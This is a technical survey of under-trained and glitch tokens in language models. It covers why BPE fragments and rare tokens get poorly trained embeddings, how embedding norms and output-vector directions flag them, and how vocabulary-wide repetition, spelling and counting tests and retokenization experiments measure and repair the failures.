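Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk point out that the common-enemy account leaves out the factor $p_{t|i}$. A model soon learns to give an unused token a tiny probability, which makes the push tiny too. The gradients for one prediction sum to zero over the vocabulary, because the probabilities add up to 1 and exactly one token is correct. The average output vector would therefore not move under plain gradient descent. The steps no longer cancel under Adam, because the running average $v$ turned out to be roughly proportional to a token's frequency. A token 10,000 times rarer than another therefore has an effective learning rate about 100 times higher. Its small pushes become large steps, and the average vector moves away from the origin.

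To test this, they gave every token the same averaged $v$. In a model with 125 million parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the length of the average vector fell from 82% to 3% of the vectors' average length. The loss fell slightly, from 3.03 to 2.97. For models with 1.3 and 2.6 billion parameters and a standard amount of training text, the loss was slightly worse after the change.

Very different arrangements of the output vectors can give almost equally good predictions, partly because the softmax is unaffected by a shift common to all of them. If training adds the same vector $c$ to every output vector, every score changes by $h \cdot c$, which the softmax cancels. The drift of rare tokens therefore matters only relative to that of the other tokens.

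Yu, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*, measured the harm done by one part of the gradient. They trained a six-layer model on Wikipedia text, classed the rarest 20% of its vocabulary as rare, and switched off parts of the gradient on those tokens' vectors. In normal training, perplexity, which expresses uncertainty as a number of equally likely options, was 814 for rare tokens. Removing the pushes from places where another rare token was correct lowered it only to 645. Removing the pushes from places where a non-rare token was correct made it almost ten times lower than that.

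Their proposed training method weakens the harmful pushes. In a separate comparison, it cut rare-token perplexity from 439 to 75 and left overall perplexity unchanged at 15.51. It also raised the number of different rare tokens in the model's writing from 91 to 345, compared with 300 in the human text. Ordinary training had evidently made rare tokens too unlikely.

The title of their paper makes the wider claim that rare tokens cause the vectors of the whole vocabulary to crowd into a narrow cone. Rare tokens can't be the only cause. *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (2023) reports that ByT5 and CANINE-c, which work with bytes or characters and so have no rare word pieces, seem to show even more crowding.

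A very low score is mostly right for a fragment such as " practition", which is hardly ever the correct next token. The model gives it some probability mainly where " practitioner" would fit, so training lowers its score most strongly in those places. But a repetition test requires the model to output exactly this token, so a model may fail the test even if it processes the fragment correctly as input.

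### When the two vectors are one

In a model with tied embeddings, the gradient on the shared vector is the sum of the input part and the output part. The input part is zero in most batches, but the output part acts at every step. The 755 dimensions of the GPT-2 example therefore move from their random starting values towards the common region, along with those of other rare tokens.

Gao and colleagues describe a conflict that arises when the same vector serves as a token's input and output vector. The vector should carry the token's meaning as an input, but as an output it has to keep the token's score low in nearly every context. Almost all of a rare token's training comes from its use as an output, so the vector that the first layer reads contains little information except that the token is an unlikely answer.

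Tying the input and output embeddings should therefore change the kind of mistake the model makes with rare tokens. When the embeddings are tied, the vectors of rare tokens resemble one another, so the model might confuse these tokens with each other. When they are separate, each rare token's input vector keeps its own arbitrary direction, so the mistakes should vary more from token to token.

Models that tie their input and output vectors do not necessarily fail more often. Google's Gemma 2B and Cohere's Command R+ both tie them, but Land and Bartolo confirmed 3,161 of 5,117 suspect tokens in Gemma 2B and only 75 of 5,012 in Command R+. They confirmed 67 tokens in GPT-2 XL, which also ties its vectors, and 200 in GPT-J, which has the same vocabulary but separate input and output vectors. Land and Bartolo attribute the difference between these two models to GPT-J's training text, which was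 less like the text used to build the tokenizer.

### Two routes to failure

The derivations so far describe one way a model could go wrong when it reads a fragment: training has barely changed the fragment's input vector, and the later layers never learned to handle it.

A vector can also be well trained, but only in one setting. The clearest examples are single-byte tokens. Half of the 256 in Qwen3.8-27B serve only to spell out characters that have no token of their own. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the median valid token in this half would occur about 700 million times in a training text as large as the one reported for the earlier Qwen3. That is ample training, and the lengths of the vectors are consistent with it. But nearly all of those occurrences are inside rare characters, because common characters have their own tokens. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such a vector stands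 for something like "second byte of an uncommon Chinese character".

They had earlier converted this model to read and write only bytes. After the conversion, the model still handled English almost as well as before, but it needed further training on scripts that use several bytes per character. That fits the explanation, but it is not a clean test because the conversion also removed every token longer than one byte from the vocabulary.

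Absorption into a longer token can't produce this second kind of failure by itself, because the absorbed occurrences don't train the fragment's input vector. Only the remaining occurrences do, and for " practition" these are nearly all misspelled or broken forms of one word. They are few and similar, so both explanations could apply. A purer case would be a token that remains separate but always follows the same neighbour, and such a token may not be rare. DeepSeek's "CHANTABILITY" would be an example if the tokenizer usually splits "MERCHANTABILITY" into "MER" and "CHANTABILITY".

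The two explanations lead to different expectations:

| Behaviour | Vector barely trained | Vector trained in one setting |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | An unrelated word, perhaps a different one in each prompt | The containing word, nearly every time |
| Refusal | Plausible, for example a reply that the string is missing | Unlikely, because the model reads an ordinary word |
| Loops | Possible | Unlikely |
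| Spelling | Letters unrelated to the token | Letters of the containing word, including some that the fragment lacks |

The entry for loops has the weakest support, because nothing in the gradients implies that a poorly trained input makes a model repeat itself. Repetition may just be what some models do when no continuation has a high probability. Spelling errors are also weak evidence unless someone records which letters were wrong.

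Real cases won't always fit into one column. DeepSeek-V3 treated "asarangang" as various words beginning with "a", so it had apparently learned something about the token's first letter but very little about the word it came from.

A better test would put the fragment where the containing word makes no sense, such as in a list of passwords or the name of a database column. If the vector has been trained in only one setting, the model should still produce the containing word, whereas if it has barely been trained, the errors should change with the prompt. Asking the model what the string means, or which of two strings it matches, would also help, because it can answer without writing the token. A model that passes those tests and fails only when asked to repeat the string probably has a problem with the output vector.

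Extra training would separate the explanations more decisively. An undertrained vector should improve with a few hundred more occurrences of almost any kind. A vector trained in one setting would need varied examples, because more copies of the same software licence would do nothing.

### From a poorly determined vector to unstable output

The weak step in this argument is the assumption that a poorly determined vector causes trouble. The input vector is $a + \delta$, where $a$ is the part that training fixed and $\delta$ is the part left to chance. For a small $\delta$, the model's scores change by approximately $J\delta$, where $J$ holds the derivatives of the scores with respect to the input vector in that particular context. Rarity is a reason to expect a sizeable $\delta$, but not a large $J\delta$, because the later layers may be insensitive to the directions that training left undetermined,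 or the neighbouring tokens may make the word obvious whatever the vector contains.

Land and Bartolo tested 49,575 tokens in OLMo v1.7. A token failed if the model never gave it a probability of at least 1% in prompts designed to make the model repeat it. Of the 993 tokens whose input vectors looked most suspect, 175 (18%) failed, compared with 16 (about 0.03%) of the remaining 48,582. The failure rate was several hundred times higher among the most suspect tokens, but about four in five of them still passed.

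Land and Bartolo say that a token can pass the test and still lead to wrong behaviour. The threshold is strict and the prompts repeat the token many times, so the true share of harmful tokens could be well above 18%. But not every token with a suspect vector should be counted as a glitch token.

Yu and colleagues froze the vectors of the rarest 20% of the vocabulary at their random starting values while the rest of the model trained as usual. Overall perplexity was 20.78, against 20.77 in the normal run. Perplexity on frequent tokens improved slightly, from 16.58 to 16.48, but on rare tokens it rose from 814 to 3,018.

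The model could therefore predict ordinary text well even with random vectors for its rare tokens. Those tokens still occurred in the training text, so the later layers had a chance to learn what each frozen vector meant. They have no such chance with a fragment that hardly ever occurs, so its case is worse than that of the frozen tokens. The experiment also measured how well the model predicted rare tokens, but didn't separately measure what it wrote after reading one. Rare tokens make up so little of the text that a serious fault in the few places they occur would barely change the overall figure.

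## Token counts and embedding measurements

If training leaves rare tokens with poorly determined vectors, their rarity should be detectable from the weights. This would be useful because few developers publish their training text, so outsiders can rarely count how often a token appeared in it. The weights of open models are public, and Land and Bartolo developed a way to use them in place of the missing counts. Several later studies have reused their method.

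### Finding rare tokens in the weights

The simplest indicator is the length of a token's input vector:

$$\|e_t\| = \sqrt{\sum_k e_{t,k}^2}$$

A short embedding vector suggests a rare token. This test works best in models that apply weight decay to the vectors of unused tokens. In other models, an unused token stands out only if training has lengthened the other vectors, which can take a while. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) examined OLMo-1B, a small open model, after 20 billion tokens of training. When the model had separate input and output vectors, nearly all the input vectors still had lengths between 0.8 and 1.0, close to their starting values.

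The length of the input vector is also a poor guide in models with tied embeddings. In GPT-2, for example, many of the longest vectors belong to rare tokens, including glitch tokens, according to *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026). A search for short vectors in that model would miss them.

Land and Bartolo therefore also use the direction of the output vectors. They start with a set $N$ of tokens known to be unused, such as reserved placeholders, and average their output vectors. The indicator for any other token $t$ is its cosine distance from this average:

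$$\bar u = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{s \in N} u_s, \qquad d(t) = 1 - \frac{u_t \cdot \bar u}{\|u_t\|\,\|\bar u\|}$$

A distance near 0 means that $u_t$ points in nearly the same direction as the unused tokens, and a distance of 1 means that it is at right angles to them. The distance does not depend on the length of $u_t$. But the method requires some tokens that are known to be unused, and in a model with tied embeddings someone has to pick them out by hand. Researchers who train their own models can reserve them in advance. *From Where Words Come* (2026), a study of tokenizers for program code, reserved three in each of its models.

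Both indicators only rank the vocabulary from most to least suspicious, so Land and Bartolo had to choose a cutoff. They applied the repetition test to the top 2% of each vocabulary to keep the amount of prompting manageable. The test's 1% probability threshold is also a choice. A token with a probability of 2% passes, although a model that always writes its most probable token would almost certainly write something else.

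Because OLMo v1.7's training text is public, the method could be checked against how often each token occurred there. The indicators correlated strongly with these counts across the whole range of frequencies, not just among the rarest tokens. The shortlist of 993 tokens with the shortest input vectors included 175 of the 191 failures in the whole vocabulary, or 92%. A shortlist based on the output vectors included 178.

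The shortlist misses few failures, although most of the tokens on it pass. The 16 failures outside the shortlist may have fallen just beyond the cut-off, or they may have failed for a reason unrelated to a short input vector.

Some later work uses vector length to explain behaviour. Sawada and Goyal (2025), in *Train It and Forget It*, studied how Qwen-2-7B-Instruct responds when the same text is split into tokens in unusual ways. The groups of text most sensitive to the change tended to contain tokens with shorter input vectors. Under-trained tokens could be the reason, but text with rare tokens also tends to be specialised and difficult, so a model might handle it less reliably even if every vector were well trained.

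### The same vocabulary with different training text

GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters, and OLMo v1.7 have nearly the same tokenizer, so they have nearly the same fragments. Land and Bartolo confirmed 10 under-trained tokens in GPT-NeoX but 178 in OLMo.

They attribute such differences to the training text. GPT-NeoX and Pythia were trained on essentially the same text as the tokenizer, but OLMo was not. Pythia's count of 14 is close to GPT-NeoX's, which supports this explanation.

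The few tokens that remain in GPT-NeoX are largely fragments. "FFIRMED" comes from "AFFIRMED", which American appeal courts write at the end of a ruling, and " affidav" comes from " affidavit". This is expected, because matching the tokenizer's training text to the model's ensures that strings frequent in one are also frequent in the other, which removes over-represented strings but not fragments. The tokenizer still merges fragments into longer tokens in the model's text, as it did in its own.

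The difference of 168 tokens suggests that mismatched text caused over 90% of the failures in OLMo. This estimate is rough because the models differ in size and in how they apply weight decay, and because a mismatch can also make fragments rarer. If OLMo's text contains fewer legal documents, it will also contain fewer misspellings of "affidavit", and " affidav" will have fewer chances to appear alone. Some of the 168 extra tokens may therefore be fragments.

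Counts for GPT-2 show a similar difference between the two causes. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* reports that many of the 141 tokens on Rumbelow and Watkins's list never occur in a 9-billion-token version of OpenWebText. The fragment " practition" has 13 recorded cases because people often misspell and break common words. A username missing from the model's training text has no similar source of examples.

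### How many fragments fail

Land and Bartolo found that typically 0.1% to 1% of the tokens in a vocabulary are severely under-trained. Some models fall outside this range. GPT-NeoX has 10 such tokens, about 0.02% of its vocabulary, and Gemma 2B has 3,161, about 1.2%.

Fragments are much more common than that. At 4%, the lowest of Sun and colleagues' estimates, a vocabulary of 50,000 entries would contain about 2,000 fragments. Even if all 10 confirmed tokens in GPT-NeoX were fragments, only about one fragment in 200 would have failed. In OLMo, where Land and Bartolo tested the whole vocabulary, the share would be below 10% even if all 191 failures were fragments.

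This calculation combines studies that use different definitions and counting methods, and nobody seems to have applied Sun and colleagues' criteria to this tokenizer. Its fragments might be half or twice as common as assumed. The conclusion that these two models can repeat most fragments on request holds in either case. The fragments may still cause other errors, and a repetition test doesn't cover noisy and misspelled input, which is Sun and colleagues' main concern.

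Researchers have seldom counted the reverse, the share of under-trained tokens that are fragments. Land and Bartolo give examples by category. The share must vary a great deal between models, since fragments make up most of the short list for GPT-NeoX but probably not most of the long one for OLMo.

For *MUTANT* (2025), a study of tokenizers for Indian languages, researchers trained two models of about a billion parameters whose vocabularies were the same for the first 90% of entries. Ordinary BPE filled the last 10% in one model, and entries spanning several words filled it in the other. The model with ordinary BPE had far more tokens whose vectors were close to those of dummy tokens that the researchers had planted. The late merges of ordinary BPE evidently produce many rarely used tokens, but the comparison doesn't show whether these are fragments or just uncommon words.

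### Pieces of characters that are not rare

Zhang and colleagues' study of byte tokens shows that a fragment need not be rare. The 128 "high" bytes, with values from 80 to FF, are pieces of characters, just as "rastructure" is a piece of a word.

Qwen3.8's training text is private, so Zhang and colleagues estimated token counts from 540 MB of public text in 33 languages. They tokenized this sample and weighted the results by six guesses about the mixture of languages, code, mathematics and conversation in the real training text. High bytes were 0.15% to 0.27% of all tokens in the five more conventional mixtures and 0.66% in the sixth, where less common languages made up a tenth of the text.

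The median valid high byte would occur about 19 million times per trillion tokens. The developers of Qwen3.8 haven't said how many tokens they used, but at the 36 trillion reported for Qwen3, the median byte would occur about 700 million times, the figure mentioned earlier. At that total, 82 of the 115 valid high bytes would each occur more than 100 million times, and 11 would each occur fewer than 10 million times. Three did not appear in the sample.

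These tokens are common because so many characters have no token of their own. Each rare character leaves only a few bytes over, but thousands of characters share the same bytes. The number of leftover bytes depends on how well the vocabulary covers the script. With Qwen3.8's tokenizer, high bytes are 0.003% of the tokens in Russian web text, 0.44% in Chinese and 45% in Amharic, where they are too common to be considered leftovers.

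However, the study covers only single bytes, which BPE includes from the start. A two-byte piece such as 83 BD, which the tokenizer made on the way to 能 and 都, resembles " practition" more closely. Zhang and colleagues did not measure such pieces, and Land and Bartolo found partial UTF-8 tokens among the under-trained entries of many models. The counterexample therefore shows that being a fragment does not by itself make a token rare, but not that intermediate merges are usually well trained.

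### What vector length can measure

Zhang and colleagues checked their estimates against the weights. The input matrix of Qwen3.8-27B has 243 more rows than the tokenizer has tokens. Developers often add such padding to bring a matrix to a convenient size. No text can select these rows, so they show what an untrained vector looks like in this model. The median length of these vectors is 0.23, compared with 0.93 for ordinary tokens.

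The thirteen high bytes that can't occur in valid UTF-8 have lengths like those of the padding rows. All the valid high bytes, including the three missing from the sample, are far longer, with a median of 1.07. The same thirteen bytes also differ from the valid ones in the other three models that Zhang and colleagues examined. The evidence is slightly less clear in MiniCPM5-2B because its developers set the unused rows to zero, which makes them unusable for comparison. The thirteen bytes have lengths between 0.03 and 0.33 in that model, still well below those of the trained tokens.

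Vector length therefore distinguishes tokens that never occurred in training from tokens that occurred very often. To test whether it can also measure the frequencies in between, Zhang and colleagues built a calibration curve. They grouped ordinary tokens by frequency in the public sample, with each group about three times as frequent as the one before, and took the median vector length in each group. They could then estimate how often a byte occurred by finding ordinary tokens with vectors of almost the same length.

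In Qwen3.8-27B, the median length rises from 0.78 for the rarest tokens in the sample to 1.11 for tokens that make up about 1 in 5,600 of the text. Then it falls again, to 1.05 for the most frequent tokens. Past this fold in the curve, a single length can belong either to an extremely common token or to a much rarer one. The position of the fold differs from model to model:

| Model | Median length of unused rows | Median length of ordinary tokens | Frequency at which length peaks | Frequency of high bytes, as read from length |
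|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.23 | 0.93 | 1 in 5,600 | About 4 times too low |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.20 | 0.89 | 1 in 180,000 | About 50 times too low |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 0 | 0.81 | 1 in 56,000 | About 60 times too low |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 0.02 | 1.60 | No peak found | About 10% too low |

The last column compares the estimates from vector length and from the public sample. They agree well in MiniMax and tolerably in Qwen3.8-27B. In the other two models, the high bytes lie beyond the fold, and their vector length makes them look dozens of times rarer than they are. The two Qwen models share a vocabulary, so the tokenizer can't determine where the fold lies. Zhang and colleagues think that training pulls the vectors of the most frequent tokens towards the average direction, which shortens them.

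The OLMo-1B study mentioned above found the same shape, with both output and tied vectors getting longer with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences and then shorter. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) cites earlier findings that frequent tokens have shorter vectors than rare ones, which is the reverse of Land and Bartolo's indicator. These results may not conflict, because a study of mostly common tokens would cover the falling part of the curve, while a search for unused tokens covers the other end. Even so, researchers should calibrate the measurement on a new model before treating short vectors as a sign of rare tokens.

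The fold is not much of a problem for finding fragments, because the vectors of very common tokens are still several times longer than the unused rows. A bigger problem is that the curve has no reliable points between zero and about 1 in 10 million, the lowest frequency that Zhang and colleagues say their sample can resolve. A token at that frequency would still occur 3.6 million times in 36 trillion tokens of training text. Most word fragments probably fall in that gap.

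The indicators can also miss under-trained tokens whose starting vectors were built from those of existing tokens. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025) describes adding Estonian tokens to Llama 3's vocabulary in this way after the model had been trained. The researchers note that under-training is then "not always immediately visible", since a vector that has hardly moved may already look normal. They instead measured how far each vector moved during the extra training. Outsiders can't do this with most models because developers seldom release the starting weights.

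### Relative and absolute rarity

Sun and colleagues identify fragments mainly by the ratio of a token's standalone count to its count at creation. They then say these tokens have low probability in the training text and are "therefore under-trained". This doesn't follow from the ratio, because a fragment that keeps 1% of 100 million occurrences still appears a million times. A username that keeps all of its 50 occurrences has a ratio of 1 but is much more likely to be under-trained.

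The size of modern training sets widens this gap. Finding " practition" 13 times in 9 billion tokens is a rate of about 1.4 per billion. At that rate, the fragment would appear about 52,000 times in 36 trillion tokens. The real number could be quite different, since developers filter their text and may remove many of the misspellings and broken lines that produce the fragment. But even a tenth of that estimate, 5,200, would be 400 times the original count.

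Even 52,000 examples in 36 trillion tokens may or may not be enough. The fragment's share of the training text is as small as before, and some effects of training depend on that share rather than the total number of examples. Weight decay, for instance, acts during the long gaps between examples. But the examples would come from thousands of different documents, so the fragment would appear in far more varied contexts than 13 news articles can provide.

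OLMo would be a good model for testing whether being a fragment matters beyond rarity, because its weights and training text are public. Someone could identify every fragment in the vocabulary by one of the published criteria, count how often each occurs as a separate token, and give it the repetition test alongside ordinary tokens with the same count. If both groups failed equally often, rarity would be a sufficient explanation, whereas a higher failure rate among fragments would mean that something else about them matters too. Land and Bartolo collected nearly all the necessary data, but they compared tokens by how suspicious their vectors looked, not by whether they were BPE fragments.

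## Tests of every token in a vocabulary

The most direct way to find troublesome tokens is to put every entry in a vocabulary into a prompt and score the answers. Rumbelow and Watkins did this for one vocabulary and sorted much of the output by hand. Later studies automated the scoring so they could compare models. The failure rates they report range from under 1% of a vocabulary to almost 20%, in large part because they define failure differently.

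### Repetition, spelling and length

*Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the three tasks that several later studies use. The model has to repeat a token's string, spell it with hyphens between the letters, and count its characters. For "Hello", the right answers are "Hello", "H-e-l-l-o" and 5. If the model fails any of these tasks, the token counts as a glitch token.

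Li and colleagues ran the tasks on seven models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. The models' three vocabularies have 182,517 entries between them, and 7,895 (4.3%) were glitch tokens. The researchers sorted the wrong answers into five symptoms: misspellings, refusals, unrelated answers, repetition of the question, and random characters. Random characters made up 72% of GPT-4's failures on the repetition task, but this symptom applies only to tokens without letters, so it has little to do with word fragments. Replies to glitch tokens averaged 199 tokens, compared with 59 for normal ones. Some of the extra length may be rambling, but a polite request for the missing string is also longer than a one-word answer.

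Several of their examples look like fragments. GPT-3.5 repeated "romatic" as "romantic", although the words that contain it are "aromatic" and "chromatic". Llama 2 7B spelled "atform", the end of "platform", as F-A-R-M-T-B, which has five of the six letters, but in the wrong order. The model had apparently learned something about the token's letters, but not enough to spell it.

Models also fail on ordinary words. GPT-3.5 spelled "hierarchy" as "h-y-p-h-e-r-a-r-c-h-y", perhaps because the instruction mentioned hyphens. Li and colleagues also include GPT-4's refusal to repeat a slur among their examples, although their definition excludes refusals made on safety grounds.

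On average, failing tokens made up between 2.1% and 3.4% of the text in three public collections of instructions and conversations. Severely under-trained tokens could not be that common, so the list must include tokens that the models encountered constantly in training. A few very frequent punctuation marks may account for most of the total.

### Searching for uncertain predictions

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026) use a stricter definition in *GlitchMiner*. They argue that the result of a single repetition prompt depends too much on its wording, so they require a token to fail three differently worded prompts. They also remove special tokens, partial UTF-8 tokens and unreachable tokens before testing.

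GlitchMiner saves effort by searching for the tokens that make the model's prediction most uncertain. The prompt asks the model to repeat token $t$, and the reply is already filled in up to the opening quotation mark, so the next token should be $t$ itself. The measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the prediction at that point:

$$H(t) = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid \text{prompt with } t)\,\log p(v \mid \text{prompt with } t)$$

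The entropy is 0 if the model gives all the probability to one token, and about 4.6 if it spreads the probability evenly over 100 tokens.

From a starting token $c$, the program takes the 32 tokens with the nearest input vectors and estimates their entropies from the gradient at $c$:

$$H(t) \approx H(c) + \nabla H(c) \cdot (e_t - e_c)$$

The estimate is reliable only for nearby vectors, so the search moves in short steps. The program tests the eight tokens with the highest estimates on the three repetition prompts, then continues from the one with the highest actual entropy.

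Wu and colleagues tried this on ten models, letting each method test 2,000 tokens per model. GlitchMiner found 980 glitch tokens on average. Land and Bartolo's method, which they describe as a search for short input vectors, found 886, and a clustering method from Li and colleagues found 83. The difference was large in Llama 2 7B, where GlitchMiner found 532 and the search for short vectors found 186. At least 346 of that model's failing tokens were therefore not among the 2,000 that the vector method ranked as most suspicious. The 532 tokens make up 1.7% of the model's 32,000-entry vocabulary, which is a minimum because the search stopped at 2,000 tokens.

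GlitchMiner is not well suited to finding fragments, though. Its search favours tokens that make the model's predictions uncertain, so it would tend to pass over "CHANTABILITY" if a model confidently changed it to "MERCHANTABILITY". The test also requires the model's most probable next token to be $t$. A model that wrote "practition" as two shorter tokens would produce the right text and still fail. Many fragments that the model reads well could fail this way, because training keeps their output scores low.

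Wu and colleagues also report that glitch tokens have much higher entropy than normal tokens in all ten models. They measured the entropy in one of the prompts that define the failure, so the result shows that the model is unsure how to repeat the token, but not what it writes when the token appears in the middle of a document.

### Failure rates in ten models

In *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) reused the three tasks of Li and colleagues in a system called GlitchQuiz, which adds more prompt variants. They report that it outperforms earlier detection methods, and they sent their findings to nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Both teams link glitch tokens to unsafe output, and Tang and colleagues found that this risk carries over to models with other tokenizers. A string that is one token in one vocabulary is often several in another, and in those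 cases a badly trained vector for the single token can't explain the risk.

The largest published set of failure rates comes from the same group's GlitchPatch preprint of October 2026, which is mainly about repairing glitch tokens. Tang and colleagues ran the three GlitchQuiz tasks on every vocabulary entry of ten models. The repetition rates below are their counts divided by each model's vocabulary size.

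| Model | Vocabulary | Fails any task | Fails repetition | Share of failures on counting alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128,256 | 17.17% | 9.1% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 128,256 | 12.38% | 7.8% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 262,144 | 18.42% | 9.0% | 27% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 262,144 | 13.75% | 8.3% | 18% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 248,320 | 14.20% | 7.4% | 23% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 248,320 | 12.50% | 7.0% | 21% |
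| Qwen3.8-27B | 248,320 | 11.86% | 6.8% | 20% |
| Mistral-7B | 32,000 | 19.50% | 9.6% | 29% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 154,880 | 13.20% | 7.9% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 129,280 | 15.80% | 8.6% | 22% |

To see whether these failures matter outside the tests, Tang and colleagues drew 2,000 failing tokens at random from each of five models. They put each token into a question about something with that name, a sentence to copy, and a piece of code to complete. The models failed at least one of these tasks for 70.7% of the tokens, but there was no comparison group of tokens that had passed the tests. Models can make mistakes with any token when they copy a sentence word for word or answer a question about an obscure name, so some of these failures would probably have happened anyway.

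### Why the rates are above 10%

All of these rates are more than ten times the 0.1% to 1% of tokens that Land and Bartolo consider severely under-trained. The obvious explanation is that each token has three chances to fail. Spelling and counting also require the model to know which letters a token contains. The model can learn these only from text that reveals them, and such text may not exist even for a common token.

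This explains only part of the gap. Tokens that fail only the counting task make up 15% to 29% of the failures. If repetition were the only task, the failure rates would fall by about half, to between 6.8% and 9.6%, still far above 1%.

The pass mark for repetition is also much harder to reach than Land and Bartolo's 1% probability. Tang and colleagues use greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable next token, and require the output to match the string byte for byte. Even a token with a probability of 40% fails if a misspelling has a probability of 45%. Greedy decoding also hides errors, because a token with a probability of 51% always passes the test but could fail nearly half the time in a chatbot that samples its answers.

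Tang and colleagues also include partial UTF-8 tokens, which Wu and colleagues leave out. Tang and colleagues score these tokens by bytes where the string can't be decoded. The 64-token limit on replies could cut off the spelling of a long string.

The wording of the prompt may matter more than any of this. As part of their repair method, Tang and colleagues tested failing tokens with twelve further questions each, four for each task. In Qwen3.8-27B, they set aside 1,473 tokens that no other sequence of normal tokens could replace. Among the other failing tokens, the model got all twelve questions wrong for only roughly 30, or about 0.1% of the original 29,451.

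Some of the twelve questions are easy to get right by luck, such as whether the length falls within a given range, so failing all twelve is an extreme standard. In the same model, little more than 0.01% of the vocabulary counts as glitch tokens by that standard, compared with about 12% by the lenient standard of failing any one of three. A count of glitch tokens therefore means very little without the prompts and the pass mark.

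Tang and colleagues turned off Qwen's reasoning mode. With it on, the model could write out the letters one at a time before counting them, which would probably prevent some of the counting failures. Reasoning might not help when the model misreads the token, as DeepSeek's r1 sometimes did. None of these vocabulary-wide studies tested the same tokens with reasoning on and off.

### Are the failing tokens rare?

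Tang and colleagues argue that the counting failures come from particular tokens, not just from a general weakness at counting, because at least 80% to 88% of each vocabulary passes the length task. This argument is weak by itself, because a model that miscounts one string in ten, whatever the token, would also be right on 90% of its vocabulary.

Their own benchmark results are better evidence. They checked questions from four standard tests of knowledge, science, arithmetic and programming for failing tokens. Averaged over the ten models, only 1.9% of the questions contained one, and the figure was 0.6% in GSM8K, a set of arithmetic problems in everyday English. If failing tokens made up 2% of running text, as in the collections that Li and colleagues examined, about 64% of 50-token questions would contain at least one. So nearly all the tokens that fail in these newer models are rare in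 English test questions, and the errors can't be spread evenly over the vocabulary.

That is good evidence that rarity is related to failure, but it doesn't prove that the tokens are under-trained, because a token that is rare in English can be common in Thai or in program code. In the programming test, 7.6% of the questions contained a failing token.

In two pairs of models that share a vocabulary, the larger model fails on fewer tokens. Llama 3.1 70B fails on 6,148 fewer than Llama 3.1 8B, and Gemma 4 31B on 12,242 fewer than Gemma 4 E4B. If the developers trained both sizes on the same text, as is usual within one release, every token had the same standalone count for both, so frequency alone can't explain why a token fails in one model and passes in the other.

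However, the larger models improve mostly at spelling and counting, and are only slightly better at repeating tokens. The larger Llama has 3,057 fewer tokens that fail on counting alone, which is half the difference, and only 1,684 fewer repetition failures. In Gemma, repetition accounts for 1,724 of the 12,242. Frequency could therefore still explain most of the repetition failures.

Models with similar totals can have different glitch tokens. Li and colleagues compared the lists and found that Llama 2 7B and 13B had 1,070 glitch tokens in common, which they call a similarity of 34%. They attribute the difference to model size, since they regard both models as trained on the same data. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also share a vocabulary, and their lists were 65% similar. OpenAI hasn't published the training text of either, so that figure is harder to interpret. In the Llama models, most failures seem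 to depend on something besides the token's frequency, although Li and colleagues don't separate repetition from the other two tasks in this comparison.

### Fragments among the failures

None of these studies counts how many failing tokens are fragments or shows how the failure rate changes with a token's standalone count. This is the most important gap in the vocabulary-wide evidence, because the tests cover every fragment and the results needed to fill it already exist.

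Li and colleagues sort the tokens on their lists by the characters they contain, which gives a rough upper limit on the share that are word fragments. A word fragment such as "ngthen" would normally count as a "letter token", a string of letters that doesn't form a word. Letter tokens make up about 6% of the failures in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and between 18% and 27% in the other five models. The share of word fragments should be lower, because this group also contains tokens such as " davidjl". But the limit doesn't cover fragments made of punctuation or accented letters, which would go into other groups.

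Fragments can't be the only tokens that fail in Qwen3.8-27B. Sun and colleagues' estimates for a different model ranged from 4% to 10% of plain-ASCII entries being fragments. If 10% of Qwen's whole vocabulary were fragments and every one of them failed, they would account for about 24,800 of the 29,451 failures. At 4%, they would account for about 9,900, or a third. But the totals are consistent with either nearly all fragments failing or hardly any.

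Tang and colleagues name one clear case in Qwen3.8-27B, where "rastructure" fails at least one of the three tasks and "Infrastructure" passes all of them. The two strings overlap almost completely, so the pair suggests that the model's knowledge of the letters in the long token doesn't transfer to the short one. This is only one pair, though, and the model may have treated the fragment as a typing error.

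Fragments also create a practical problem for this kind of test. The instruction in the GlitchPatch preprint is "Repeat the string:", followed by a space and the target. If the program inserts the target as text, the tokenizer attaches the space to the word, and " rastructure" may split into different tokens. The model would then never receive the fragment, so a pass wouldn't show that it can repeat it. Inserting the token's number directly avoids this, but the preprint doesn't specify which method was used.

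Tang and colleagues say they will release their data when the paper is published. Someone with the pass or fail result for each token could make the comparison suggested earlier for OLMo, using standalone counts estimated from public text. The fragments and the ordinary tokens should also match in script and length for these tasks, because long strings are harder to spell and count.

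## Experiments that keep the text and change the tokens or their vectors

A rare token often spells an odd string, and a model might fail on that string however it is tokenized. Retokenization tests this by giving the same model the same text as a different sequence of tokens. Any change in the answer must then come from the tokens. If the model fails on "rastructure" as one token but succeeds when it is split into two, the string itself was not too hard.

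The largest experiments of this kind are in the GlitchPatch preprint. Tang and colleagues give the example of "fortawesome", a single token. Their model described an icon library when asked about "fort awesome" with a space, but a fort-building game when asked about "fortawesome". When they replaced the token with other tokens for the same letters, the answer was relevant again. In the results below, a token counts as failing if the model failed any of their three tests on it (repeating it, spelling it and counting its characters), and as fixed if the model passes all three after the change.

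### Deleting merge rules

The simplest way to keep a failing token out of a model's input is to delete the merge rule that creates it, so that the tokenizer leaves its two parts separate. Tang and colleagues did this in two models, deleting the rules for all of each model's failing tokens at once.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Failing tokens before deletion | 22,026 | 29,451 |
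| Fixed | 36.82% (about 8,100) | 40.73% (about 12,000) |
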